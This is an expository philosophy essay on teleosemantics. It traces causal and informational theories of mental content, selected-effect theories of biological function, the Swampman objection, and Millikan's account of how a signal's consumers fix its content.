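# Teleosemantics: how Millikan and Neander ground representation in biological function, and what reward signals represent

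## Before 1984: how a physical state can be about something and be wrong

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain why a mental state is about one thing and not another at least partly by biological function, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. They hold that what a state represents depends on what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured that state for doing, or favoured in the systems that make and use it. Ruth Millikan published one of the first detailed versions in 1984, based on how a creature uses its representations. Karen Neander later developed a rival version based on what causes them. The question of what a state represents arises for any internal state that scientists treat as standing for something, including the reward signals from which animals and some computer programs learn.

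Franz Brentano (1838–1917) thought that a mental state somehow presents an object to the mind, so that nobody can want chocolate unless chocolate is in some way present to them. The puzzle named after him is how a physical thing could do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Roderick Chisholm with one argument for doubting that it can. If the sun shines on a garden, both the sun and the garden must exist, and the same is true of any physical relation. But Billy can love Santa although there is no Santa, so being about something does not seem to be a physical relation.

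Philosophers who resist that conclusion need an explanation of representation, and Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, stated the minimum requirement for one. It should have the form "R represents S if and only if condition C holds", where C contains no word like "means", "refers" or "believes". A red octagon means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, but this explanation fails the requirement because their agreement already consists of thoughts with meanings.

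### The paper and the cat

Suppose someone glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. Philosophers call the brain state involved, presumably some pattern of neural activity, the vehicle, and they write its name in capitals, CAT, to distinguish it from cats. The paper is the target, Robert Cummins's term for the thing to which the person applies the vehicle on a given occasion. The content is what the vehicle represents, here cat, and it determines which targets the vehicle fits. Because the paper is not a cat, the target does not fit the content, and this mismatch is called misrepresentation.

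A theory of content has to account for misrepresentation from the start. If CAT applies to all cats and to nothing else, then someone who applies it to a dog while trying to label what is there has made a mistake. Without the possibility of error, a state that means cat would be no different from a state that means whatever triggers it. Many philosophers, often with Paul Grice's 1957 work in mind, therefore regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing. The point extends beyond belief, since memories can be inaccurate, perceptions can be illusory, and a muscle can execute a motor instruction incorrectly.

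### The simplest causal theory

Fodor knew of only two natural relations that anyone had proposed as the basis of representation, resemblance and causation, and he thought resemblance was certainly wrong. If a thought resembles a tiger, the tiger also resembles the thought, but the tiger doesn't represent the thought. Resemblance also can't determine which of two similar things is represented. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, and it is apparently a photograph of Judy because of the part she played in producing it. Examples like this helped to turn philosophers towards causal theories after Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* treats as the start of the modern debate.

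On the simplest causal theory, states of type R represent Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. This theory gives the wrong result for the paper in the street.

1. Cats cause CAT states, so cats belong to the content of CAT.
2. On this occasion crumpled paper causes a CAT state.
3. By the theory, whatever causes CAT states belongs to their content, so crumpled paper belongs to it too.
4. The content of CAT is therefore not "cat" but "cat or crumpled paper".
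5. The thing in the street is crumpled paper. It fits that content, and the person has made no mistake.

The same reasoning rules out every other candidate for an error. A mistake needs a cause outside the representation's content, but the theory includes every cause in the content. Fodor named this the disjunction problem because each additional cause adds an "or" to the content. He also gave a more general version of the argument. A picture can resemble something that is only possible, such as a unicorn, but only something actual can cause anything. So if a state of affairs S causes a representation R, then S obtains, and if S is also the condition under which R is true, then R is true. The theory can therefore assign R a truth condition only when that condition is already met. Fodor did not claim the argument was decisive, and he still thought some causal account was the best hope for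 a science of the mind that takes beliefs seriously.

A theory that counts only reliable causes still cannot account for every error, because some mistakes are perfectly reliable, as Cummins (1989) points out in the chapter *Covariance II*. A person who cannot tell shrews from mice will take shrews for mice every time, so the theory yields the content "mouse or shrew". The theory may exclude crumpled paper, which rarely makes anybody think of cats. But even a rare cause becomes reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail, since the same paper in the same wind and the same bad light will produce the same state.

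Another repair, which goes back to Stampe, counts only what causes the state under normal conditions, in good light and at a sensible distance. This excludes the paper, blows to the head and doses of LSD, but not the pattern of light on the retina, which lies between the cat and the CAT state even in good viewing conditions. It also doesn't explain why the content should be "cat" and not "cat in good light".

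Errors of perception are only part of the problem. In Boghossian's example in *Naturalizing Content*, a thought about platypuses leads someone to think that cows are mammals. The person hasn't mistaken anything for a cow, but something other than a cow has caused a COW state, so on the simple theory COW now means "cow or platypus-thought". Better perception would not solve this, because a large part of the purpose of thought is to think about absent things. Cummins points out that the theory can also make content too narrow. Many cats never cause a CAT state in anyone, so if the content includes exactly the things that cause the state, CAT applies only to cats that somebody has noticed.

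Explaining how error is possible and explaining why CAT means cat therefore amount to the same task. A theorist has to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that do not, without relying on what the state means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories, no proposed way of doing this is generally accepted.

### Information without an interpreter

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, published in 1981, began from information where the simple theory began from causation. Engineers already had a mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information a source produces. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one and so generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. The engineers' quantities are mostly averages over many signals, though, and what Dretske wanted was the particular thing that one signal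 carries. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left if the probability that there is petrol left, given the reading, is 1. A theory of content must drop k, because knowledge itself has content. Dretske called the remaining relation indication. A state of type R indicates C if and only if the probability of C, given R, is 1, provided that certain background conditions hold.

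Requiring a probability of 1 is strict, but Dretske had reasons for it. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that something is F (at 0.91) and the information that it is G (at 0.91) but not the information that it is both, since the joint probability might fall below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain in which every link meets the threshold. If each link passes the message on with a probability of 0.91, the probability from end to end can fall below 0.9. Finally, a signal could carry information without being enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

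In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes thought the demand was a mistake, but not one that ruined Dretske's general plan. Dretske defended the demand by arguing that every measurement takes some things as fixed. The spring in a gauge could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the wiring, but anyone who asks what the pointer carries information about sets such possibilities aside. He called the fixed background the channel conditions, and admitted that choosing what to count as fixed is partly pragmatic.

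Indication requires more than coincidence. If two telephones happen to ring together, neither ring carries information about the call to the other phone. But indication doesn't require a universal law, and what is indicated doesn't have to cause the indicator, since both may have a common cause. Dretske's doorbell example shows that indication can depend on local conditions. In a neighbourhood where a bell rings only when a visitor presses the button, the ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels started ringing them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor.

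Information of this kind needs no interpreter. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals that made them whether or not anyone sees them. Grice had called the relation natural meaning, as when smoke means fire or a certain rash means measles, and most later writers call it natural information. It appeals to theorists of mind because it existed before minds did, so they can use it without assuming what they need to explain.

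Unfortunately, indication cannot be false. If R indicates C, then whenever R occurs under the channel conditions, C is the case. R can represent C even when C is not the case, as when people believe false things. For Dretske, false information was no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Once squirrels start ringing the bell, it stops indicating visitors, rather than indicating them wrongly. Accepting a probability lower than 1 would not make room for error either, because, as Fodor remarked, a correlation can be more or less reliable, but there is no such thing as a miscorrelation.

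A signal also carries too much natural information for all of it to be the signal's content. A signal that something is a square carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. A signal that a liquid is water carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, since nothing can be water without them. But a child can believe that there is water in the glass without having any thought about oxygen.

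Dretske recognized that his theory had to allow for false belief, and in his 1981 book he tried to explain it through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Later an aeroplane passes and the child says "bird". The structure has occurred without that information, but it keeps the content it acquired during the lessons, so the child has a false belief.

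Cummins lists several problems with this account. It covers only learned representations, and much of the mind may be innate. Real learners are seldom perfect, so the theorist may have to define the learning period as the time when the structure happened to be a perfect indicator, and there may be no such time. The worst problem is that the date of the aeroplane's arrival makes no difference to the child in my example who sees it.

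If an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, the child would presumably have said "bird" then as well. In that case the structure never indicated birds with a probability of 1. At best it indicated birds or aeroplanes, so the disjunction problem returns.

### Three questions and a proposal

Part of the difficulty is that "how does a brain state represent a cat?" combines several questions. One is what makes a state a representation at all. Dretske was content to find traces of mentality in voltmeters and thermometers. Many philosophers are stricter and separate representations from mere detectors, mechanisms that respond to a specific stimulus by triggering a particular effect. But Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many detectors do represent.

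Another question is what makes the paper, rather than the lamp post behind it, the target of the representation, the thing that the person in the street got wrong. Even when it is clear that CAT is a representation and that the paper is its target, we still have to explain why its content is cat rather than cat-or-crumpled-paper. Teleosemantic theories can help answer all of these questions, but they mainly address content.

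Teleosemantics starts from an idea already present in what Dretske wrote about maps. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water. If a careless mapmaker prints a blue patch over dry land, the patch carries no information about water, since there is none. It still means water, because marks of its type have the job of carrying that information, and so the map is wrong. Cummins describes a fuel gauge that can be wrong in the same way. Its function is to indicate the amount of fuel, and it keeps that function when someone fills the tank with water, so a reading of "full" misrepresents the tank. In both cases, the function of the type sets a standard that a particular instance can fail to meet.

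Maps and gauges, however, get their functions from people, whose intentions are among the things that need explaining. Nobody assigned a function to a pattern of neurons, so the theory needs functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. Biology seems to supply them. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a diseased gland that cannot secrete any still has that function, which is why physiologists say that it malfunctions. Teleosemanticists usually explain such functions by a history of selection. They also take these functions to be matters of fact that imply nothing about what anyone ought to do.

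The proposal is that error is a failure to perform a function. When crumpled paper triggers a CAT state, the state, or the system that produced it, fails to perform its function, which concerns cats. This works only if the function is definite enough to concern cats alone, rather than cats or crumpled paper. Boghossian, following Fodor, doubts that it is, because he thinks the facts about function are indeterminate exactly where the disjunction problem arises.

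## 1973 to 1991: purpose defined by selection history

Whether the function of a CAT state can concern cats alone depends on what a function is, and around 1970 philosophers had no satisfactory account of that. Physiologists call a heart's pumping its function and its thumping a side effect, although both are regular effects of the same beating muscle. Carl Hempel had proposed in 1959 that a part's function is whatever it does to keep the organism in proper working order. But Cummins pointed out in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that a thing is in working order just when it can perform its functions, so the proposal is circular. Reading "working order" as health doesn't help much either, since breeding kills some salmon whose reproductive organs are surely performing their function.

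### Wright's two clauses

In his 1973 article *Functions*, Larry Wright instead asked why the part is there at all. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in a paper also called *Functions*, thought that much of the later work had refined Wright's idea, even where the writers denied it. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds an earlier version of the idea in three papers that Goblot, a French philosopher of science, wrote at the beginning of the twentieth century.

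In Wright's 1976 formulation, the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z results from X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Hearts are there because they pump, but their thumping does not explain why animals have them. Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, and to work for creationists as well as Darwinians, so he left the "does" in the second clause without a tense.

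Both clauses cause problems. A diseased heart that no longer pumps fails the first, so on this analysis pumping is not its function and it can't be malfunctioning. The second counts too many effects as functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who grips an electrified pole. The current runs through him because he is holding the pole, and he is still holding it because the current prevents him from letting go. Both clauses are true, so the analysis absurdly implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added a requirement that the effect be a "virtue", which in biology means adaptive.

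The amendment deals with the pole, but Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, had already objected to Wright's use of "because". Wright had denied that "because X does Z" is short for "because things like X have done Z in the past". He allowed that X might be there now because Xs do Z now. Millikan remarked that Wright never explained how one fact about the present could bring about another. The pumping of my ancestors' hearts can be part of what produced my heart, but my heart's pumping this morning can't be, even though it keeps me alive.

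### Functions without history

Cummins thought that philosophers should stop using functions to explain why things are there. That kind of explanation works for a sundial, because somebody put the pointer in place believing that it would cast a shadow, but not for a heart, which nobody put in place. An organism's parts depend on its genetic plan, and selection can eliminate organisms with bad plans but never changes a plan. Cummins's example is the contractile vacuole, a small structure that expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Marine species have it too, although they have no excess water to expel, and its presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups.

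He proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Each worker on an assembly line can do many things, but a worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line turns out its product. More exactly, x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of how s manages to do G, if and only if x can do F in s and the analysis adequately explains s's capacity to do G partly by citing x's capacity to do F.

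The heart's thumping contributes to the overall noise of the circulatory system, so it might seem to qualify as a function, but Cummins answered that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, and that the parts are organized in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does poorly on all three criteria. Cummins accepted that, as a result, talk of functions can be more or less appropriate.

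This describes much of physiology. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, anatomists would still speak of functions when explaining how the wing makes flight possible. The phrase "capable of" causes the difficulty. Cummins says outright that if something's function is to pump, it must be able to pump. A heart too diseased to pump therefore doesn't have that function and can't fail at it. Millikan makes the same point with clouds. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose, and a cloud that passes over without raining hasn't malfunctioned. This result is unacceptable for a theory of content, because the theory's account of error depends on states that have a function and fail to perform it.

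Some philosophers who favour Cummins's approach reply that biology doesn't need malfunction, at least not as a natural fact. Others, including Boorse, treat abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. The statistical account gives poor results where failure is common. Attracting a mate is the function of a mating display, even though most displays may fail. On this account, if an epidemic disabled nearly every pineal gland, the disabled glands would be normal and the few that still secreted melatonin would be abnormal.

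Cummins's evolutionary objection is less damaging than it looks. The historical theories of Millikan and Neander require only that selection affects which genes are available to inherit, and it does this without changing any individual's genes.

### Millikan's families

Millikan's 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, defines functions in terms of copying. One thing is a reproduction of another, in some respect, if it has a certain character because the other has it, so that a different original would have led to a correspondingly different copy. A photocopy is a reproduction of a page in this sense. Things that share a character through repeated copying from the same originals form what she calls a reproductively established family. Genes, handshakes and spoken words all form such families.

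Millikan's account needs an extra step for hearts, because no heart is a copy of another heart. A scar on a mother's heart, for example, doesn't reappear in her child's. The child inherits copies of genes, and those genes spread partly because they built hearts. Hearts therefore form a higher-order family, whose members come from producers with the function of producing them. A malformed heart also belongs to the family if the process that formed it was close enough to the usual one. Millikan doesn't say exactly how close, and she accepts that there will be borderline cases when the producer has partly failed.

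With families in place, she can define a direct proper function. Slightly simplified, a member m of a family with the character C has the direct proper function F if and only if

1. some of m's ancestors performed F;
2. having C helped them to perform it, so that things with C performed F more often than things without C; and
3. this correlation between C and F is part of the explanation of why m exists.

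For a heart, C is roughly its structure and F is pumping. The definition puts no condition on what m itself can do. A heart that has never pumped meets all three conditions through its ancestry, so it has the function of pumping even though it fails to perform it.

This is also why the title counts language and thought among "biological categories". Millikan's examples of function categories include kidneys, thermometers, greeting rituals, and words for green. All of these categories can have defective members, and resemblance doesn't determine membership. Driftwood shaped like an oar isn't an oar, and scratches that a glacier leaves on a rock may look like the word "green" without being a word. Conversely, a can opener built on an entirely new principle may resemble no earlier can opener, and it is still a can opener even if it doesn't open cans. A thing belongs to such a category because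 of where it came from and what its predecessors (or the devices that made it) were for. Its present powers are good evidence of membership but don't constitute it. Hearts are the obvious example, and Millikan claims that words and beliefs belong to categories of the same sort.

### New things with functions: the octopus

Most thoughts are new, which seems to be a problem for a theory that explains function by ancestry. Millikan addresses this with the example of camouflage. Her book uses a chameleon, but an octopus is a more vivid example because it can match a patch of gravel unlike anything any octopus has rested on before. No ancestor ever displayed this exact pattern, so the pattern has no direct proper function.

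The mechanism that produces patterns in an octopus's skin has the function of matching those patterns to the octopus's surroundings, because earlier mechanisms of its type helped octopuses survive by doing so. Millikan calls this a relational function, since it specifies only how the product must relate to something else. When an octopus settles on speckled grey gravel, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of producing a speckled grey pattern, which is an adapted function. The pattern's own function, hiding the octopus on that gravel, is a derived function because it comes from the mechanism that made the pattern.

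In Millikan's rough definition, an item has a derived proper function F if the device that produced it had F as a proper function in the circumstances, and if such devices normally bring F about by producing an item like this one. Error is possible here too. If poor light or an injury leads the mechanism to produce brown stripes when the octopus is on grey gravel, the stripes still have the function of hiding the octopus, but they hide it poorly.

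Critics have doubted that Millikan's notion of derived proper functions covers every new trait that appears during an individual's lifetime. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends it against Garson and Papineau, who prefer to widen the notion of selection to include selection among things that persist without being copied.

### Normal conditions

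A mouse tends to run from cats, but not when it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. Any account of functions has to say which circumstances count, and many writers say only "normal conditions". Millikan argues that the obvious definitions of this phrase fail. Defining normal conditions as those in which the thing works properly would be circular. They can't be average conditions, since the average place in the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero. They can't be the average conditions for mice either, because if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, space would become the average condition, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. The best conditions for a mouse also won't do, because those include a world without cats.

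Millikan defines normality historically too, and writes "Normal" with a capital to separate it from the statistical notion. A Normal explanation describes how earlier members of a family performed their function on the occasions that led to more members being produced. Normal conditions are the ones that such an explanation has to mention, and they can be rare. A sperm has the function of fertilizing an egg, so one Normal condition is that an egg be within reach. Very few sperm ever meet that condition, but there would be no sperm today if none had. Millikan later uses the same notion to say that a representation can have a definite content even if it is true only occasionally.

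### Neander's definition, and selection for

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a narrower theory, meant for physiology. She defines an item's proper function as whatever items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the item's underlying genotype. Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes, through one's own offspring or through relatives one helps.

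Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping caused them to be selected. Elliott Sober illustrated this kind of difference in 1984 with a toy that sorts balls by letting them drop through layers of smaller and smaller holes. All the smallest balls are green, so only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because only small balls fit through the holes. Likewise, evolution has favoured animals whose hearts thump, but the thumping made no difference, since a silent heart that pumped blood would have spread just as well and a noisy one that moved no blood would not have spread.

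This partly answers Boghossian's doubt about whether functions are definite enough. Even if two effects occurred together in every animal that ever lived, selection may have been for only one of them. But the distinction doesn't help when both effects contributed to reproduction. The heart circulates blood by pumping, and supplies tissues with oxygen by circulating blood. Each step helped ancestors to reproduce, so there was selection for each. If a representation's function has several steps like this, the theory needs another way to choose among them.

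Some genes spread by damaging sperm that carry rival genes, which harms the animal. This effect is selected for, but biologists don't normally call it a function. Buller thinks that when Neander and Millikan say a function is a selected effect, they are probably using shorthand for a theory in which the trait's contribution to the organism's fitness also matters.

Neander and Millikan disagreed about what kind of definition the selected-effect account of function gives. Wright, Boorse and others had objected that "function" can't mean "selected effect", because William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replied that she was offering a theoretical definition, not analysing the meaning of a word. Defining gold as the element with atomic number 79 is similar, since people talked about gold long before they knew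 its atomic number. Neander wanted to keep conceptual analysis, which she thought had a role in the philosophy of science. She analysed the concept of function that biologists use, with their background theory filling in the details. The dispute matters again in the case of Swampman, because imaginary cases are a fair test of a concept but a doubtful test of a theory like Millikan's.

### Penguins, circles and norms

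Penguins' ancestors had wings that were selected for flight, yet nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are malfunctioning wings. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed, in 1993 and 1994, that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Selection usually continues after every member of a species has a trait, because harmful mutations keep appearing and their carriers leave fewer descendants. But selection requires variation, so under a strict version of the proposal, a trait would lose its function if no variants appeared for a while. Schwartz suggested in 1999 that the trait keeps its function during such a gap as long as it remains useful.

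Nanay and others have raised a different worry, that the definition is circular. To find the function of a heart, we have to know what selection favoured earlier hearts for. But if "heart" means "organ with the function of pumping blood", we already need to know the function in order to pick out the earlier hearts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Neander and Rosenberg replied in 2012 with a procedure that doesn't begin from functions:

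1. Trace the lineage of the item through the mechanisms of inheritance, from ancestor to descendant.
2. Cut the lineage wherever selection for some effect Z starts or stops.
3. Count Z as a function of the item only if there was selection for Z in its own segment.

For an emu's wing, the first step is to trace the line of forelimbs it descends from, and the second is to divide that line where selection for flying ended. The living emu comes after that point, so its wing doesn't have the function of flight. I think this answers the charge, provided that descent can settle which forelimbs correspond to each other, and biologists routinely establish that without asking what the limbs were for. It also deals with vestigial traits without requiring anyone to decide how far back counts as "recent".

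Millikan and Neander call functions normative only in the sense that an item can fall short of a standard. Someone who calls a diseased pineal gland defective is saying what selection favoured earlier glands for and what this one can't do. Advice requires a further premise about what is good for someone. For example, a tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping the intestine, but this doesn't imply that they should be left there.

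### Swampman

If functions depend on history, something without the right history has no function, however well it works. Boorse raised this objection to Wright's theory in 1976. If a population of rabbits came into existence by pure accident, with working hearts and eyes, a biologist who dissected one would say that the heart is for pumping blood. The historical theory implies that the biologist would be wrong, at least about the first generation.

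Millikan partly explains why this seems so odd. She distinguishes the function *of* a thing from what it functions *as*. A rock, for example, can function as a paperweight without that being its function. The accidental heart functions as a pump in Cummins's sense, and that may be all the biologist has a right to say. But the rabbits are a harder case than a single accidental creature would be, because they can be compared with one another. Under the historical theory, a rabbit's heart that can't pump isn't defective until selection has acted on the population, even though it seems defective next to the other rabbits' working hearts.

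Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of the problem in 1987. In his example, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. It can't recognize his friends, because it has never met them, and it means nothing by "house", because it never learned the word from houses. Davidson was writing about learning and didn't discuss natural selection, but other philosophers used the example against teleosemantics. Most people find it obvious that a creature physically identical to a thinking person would think, so these philosophers conclude that teleosemantics must be false if it implies otherwise.

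Millikan replied in 1989 that an accidental double of the reader is like fool's gold. It has all the marks by which we recognize purposes, but purpose doesn't consist in those marks, just as acidity doesn't consist in turning litmus paper red. She says we have learned to rely on the marks because nothing remotely as well engineered as a person has ever existed without the right history. This shows that our reaction to the double isn't decisive, but not that history is the essential part. If complex structure and selection history always occur together, we can't tell from real cases alone which of them matters.

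Her case depends on her argument from failure. She says that none of the double's parts could be defective, because nothing sets a standard for them. The same point applies to its thoughts. Suppose that Swampman, in his first minute, glimpses crumpled paper and goes into the state that would have been CAT in Davidson. Anyone who says that he has mistaken the paper for a cat must explain, using only facts about Swampman as he is now, why the state means cat and not cat-or-crumpled-paper. This is the disjunction problem, which is hard even with a history to draw on. An opponent can fairly reply that lacking an explanation is no reason to deny that Swampman made a mistake.

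In a 1996 paper, Neander compared Swampman with a swampcow, a chance duplicate of a cow. Biologists classify animals by descent, so a swampcow isn't a cow, and nobody thinks this refutes biology. The comparison shows that a science can have good reason to use historical categories even when they conflict with first impressions. It is less clear that psychology is such a science. Few people mind hearing that the swampcow isn't a cow, but many more would resist the claim that Swampman doesn't believe he is in a swamp.

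In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau denies that the Swampman case is "even the start of an objection". He takes teleosemantics to be a scientific reduction, like the identification of water with H₂O. We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H₂O, but that doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. I think he is right that a reduction can survive odd verdicts about imaginary cases. But chemists are justified in dismissing the imaginary liquid because they have shown how much H₂O explains, and teleosemantics needs similar explanatory success before it can dismiss Swampman.

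Papineau returned to this in 2022 in *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, where he puts the challenge more generally, as the objection that what a system represents surely depends on its present structure and not on where it came from. His answer relies on the view that the essence of a kind is whatever explains why its members have so much in common. Selection is a plausible candidate for such an essence because it explains why creatures so often have inner states that fit their surroundings and lead to useful behaviour, whereas in Swampman the same fit is a coincidence.

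Consciousness makes the objection harder to dismiss. The claim that Swampman feels nothing when he burns his hand is more difficult to accept than the claim that his heart has no function. Teleosemantics implies that he feels nothing only if combined with another premise, usually called strong representationalism, that what an experience is like is entirely a matter of what it represents. Dretske held both views by 1995 and accepted that Swampman would have no experiences. He compared Swampman to a chance duplicate of his own car. If the pointer on the duplicate's dashboard doesn't move as the tank empties, it isn't a broken fuel gauge, because it was never supposed to indicate anything.

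The comparison works for gauges. For pain, Dretske also has to say that Swampman's apparent conviction that his hand hurts is no evidence that it does, since on his view Swampman has no convictions. Millikan would add that people overrate what they can know about their own minds by introspection, a mistake she calls "meaning rationalism". She notes that Putnam and Burge had already argued that what a person means depends partly on relations to things outside the head, which cannot be known by introspection alone. If such relations can matter, she asks why historical ones can't. Her reply is good for meaning but much less convincing for whether something hurts. A teleosemanticist who finds Dretske's conclusion incredible can reject strong representationalism and keep the theory of content.

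Several of these replies rely on Swampman's being fictional, and Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that they fail because real organisms raise the same problem. Every inherited trait began with a mutation, so selection had not favoured it in any ancestor of the first animal to have it. If the mutation gave that animal a new kind of sensory state that guided it well from the start, the state has no function of its own under Neander's definition. It therefore has no content under a theory that bases content on such functions. Millikan can appeal to derived functions if older mechanisms produced the state while doing their usual work. Otherwise the teleosemanticist has to say that the first animal merely reacted usefully to its surroundings, while some of its descendants, with the same states and behaviour, represented their surroundings.

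## 1984 to 1989: Millikan's theory that use fixes content

A history of selection gives the heart a function, but the heart doesn't represent anything, so a theory of content needs more than a theory of functions. Millikan added an account of how creatures use their signals and inner states, which she set out in her 1984 book and condensed in a 1989 paper, "Biosemantics". Causal theories had looked for a state's content among its causes, but Millikan looked at the systems that respond to the state and asked what the world had to be like for their response to do any good.

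### Why she turned from causes to use

Stampe and Dretske hoped to identify special circumstances in which only the right things cause a representation. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give several of her reasons for doubting this would work. Frequency can't identify the circumstances, because a red face may be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, and all four are statistically normal causes. She also thought it uninformative to call a representation a state whose job is to detect or indicate something, unless one can explain detecting without mentioning representation. Finally, some representations are poor indicators of what they represent. A very cautious animal often gives its warning signal when nothing is wrong, but the signal still represents danger.

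Dretske can answer the objection about detection because he defined indication in terms of probabilities. The cautious animal is a harder case for him, because its signal never raised the probability of danger to 1, even while selection was favouring the signal.

Millikan added another objection in her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*. Information in Dretske's sense depends on a correlation between a type of state and a condition in the world. One person's visual system can't affect the states of anyone else's, so it can't have the function of ensuring that people in general see red only where there is red. The correlation does exist when everyone's eyes work properly. But according to Metapsychology's review of the book, Millikan thinks that producing such natural signs is a side effect, like the thumping of a heart, rather than the function of the systems that produce representations. The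 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this objection applies only if information is understood as correlation. A visual system could still have the function of responding to the red thing in front of it, an idea Neander later developed.

### From function to content

Millikan's way of finding what a signal represents has four steps.

1. Identify a producer, which makes the signal, and a consumer, which responds to it, that selection has shaped to work together.
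2. Find the consumer's proper function.
3. Consider the past occasions on which consumers performed that function by using the signal.
4. Work out how the signal had to correspond to the world for them to succeed in that way. The condition to which it had to correspond is its content.

When a beaver notices something alarming, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer and those that dive are the consumers. Slapping would be pointless if no beaver responded, and diving at the sound of a slap would waste time if beavers slapped at random. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* therefore describes the two parties as having evolved together. This requirement excludes eavesdroppers. If a wolf learned to find beavers by listening for splashes, the splash would carry information for the wolf, but it wouldn't mean "beaver here", because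 selection never favoured splashing for its effect on wolves.

The consumers dive at every splash, but this response spread because it sometimes got beavers away from a predator, so the consumers' function is escape. Whenever a beaver escaped by diving, there was danger near the splash. The splashes may have followed a shadow or a smell, and the predator may have been a wolf or a bear. An explanation of why diving helped can omit those details, but it can't omit the danger. The splash therefore means that there is danger here now. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in the same way. The behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call fixes its truth condition, which is the circumstance in which that behaviour would help them survive.

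A frog shoots out its tongue at anything suitably small and dark that moves past its eyes. When the producer and the consumer belong to one animal, as they do here, Millikan sometimes treats them as separate subsystems and sometimes as one system before and after the representation occurs. The first treatment suits the frog better, because its visual system produces a signal and its prey-catching system uses the signal to direct the tongue. The prey-catching system doesn't have to be able to think to count as a consumer.

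The prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue went, so the signal that triggers snapping means something like "frog food there". If an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past the frog, the signal occurs without food, and the frog misrepresents what is in front of it. This can happen without any part of the frog malfunctioning, since its visual system may have responded to the pellet exactly as its ancestors' did to flies.

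The example also shows how much Millikan's theory differs from a causal one. A frog can't see that something is nutritious, because nutritious things have no distinctive appearance. The signal can still represent food on Millikan's theory, because snapping benefited frogs by getting them food.

### The mapping rule

When ancestral frogs snapped, they needed oxygen and gravity as well as food. If a signal's content included everything required for success, the frog's signal would mean "food there, in the presence of oxygen and gravity", which is absurd.

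Millikan avoids this result by requiring the represented condition to vary with the signal according to a rule. Suppose that S is the set of signals a producer can make, and W is a set of possible conditions in the world. A mapping rule m pairs each signal s in S with a condition m(s) in W, and s is true if and only if m(s) obtains. For the beaver, the rule is:

m(splash at time t and place p) = danger at time t near place p.

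A splash that comes ten minutes later, or from farther upstream, represents danger ten minutes later or farther upstream. Even a simple splash therefore has a kind of structure, so Millikan calls it "articulate."

The honeybee's dance, another of her examples, has a richer rule. A forager that has found nectar runs across the comb. The angle between its run and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the sun's direction and the nectar's, as seen from the hive, and the duration of the run corresponds to the distance. Rotating the dance by 20 degrees changes the direction it represents by 20 degrees. Bees that follow the dance will find nectar if it is where the rule places it, and otherwise their flight will generally be wasted.

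Oxygen and gravity are not part of the frog's rule, so the signal does not represent them, even though the frog needs both to succeed. A signal at a different time or for a different spot represents food at that time and spot, but no variation in the signal corresponds to a variation in oxygen or gravity.

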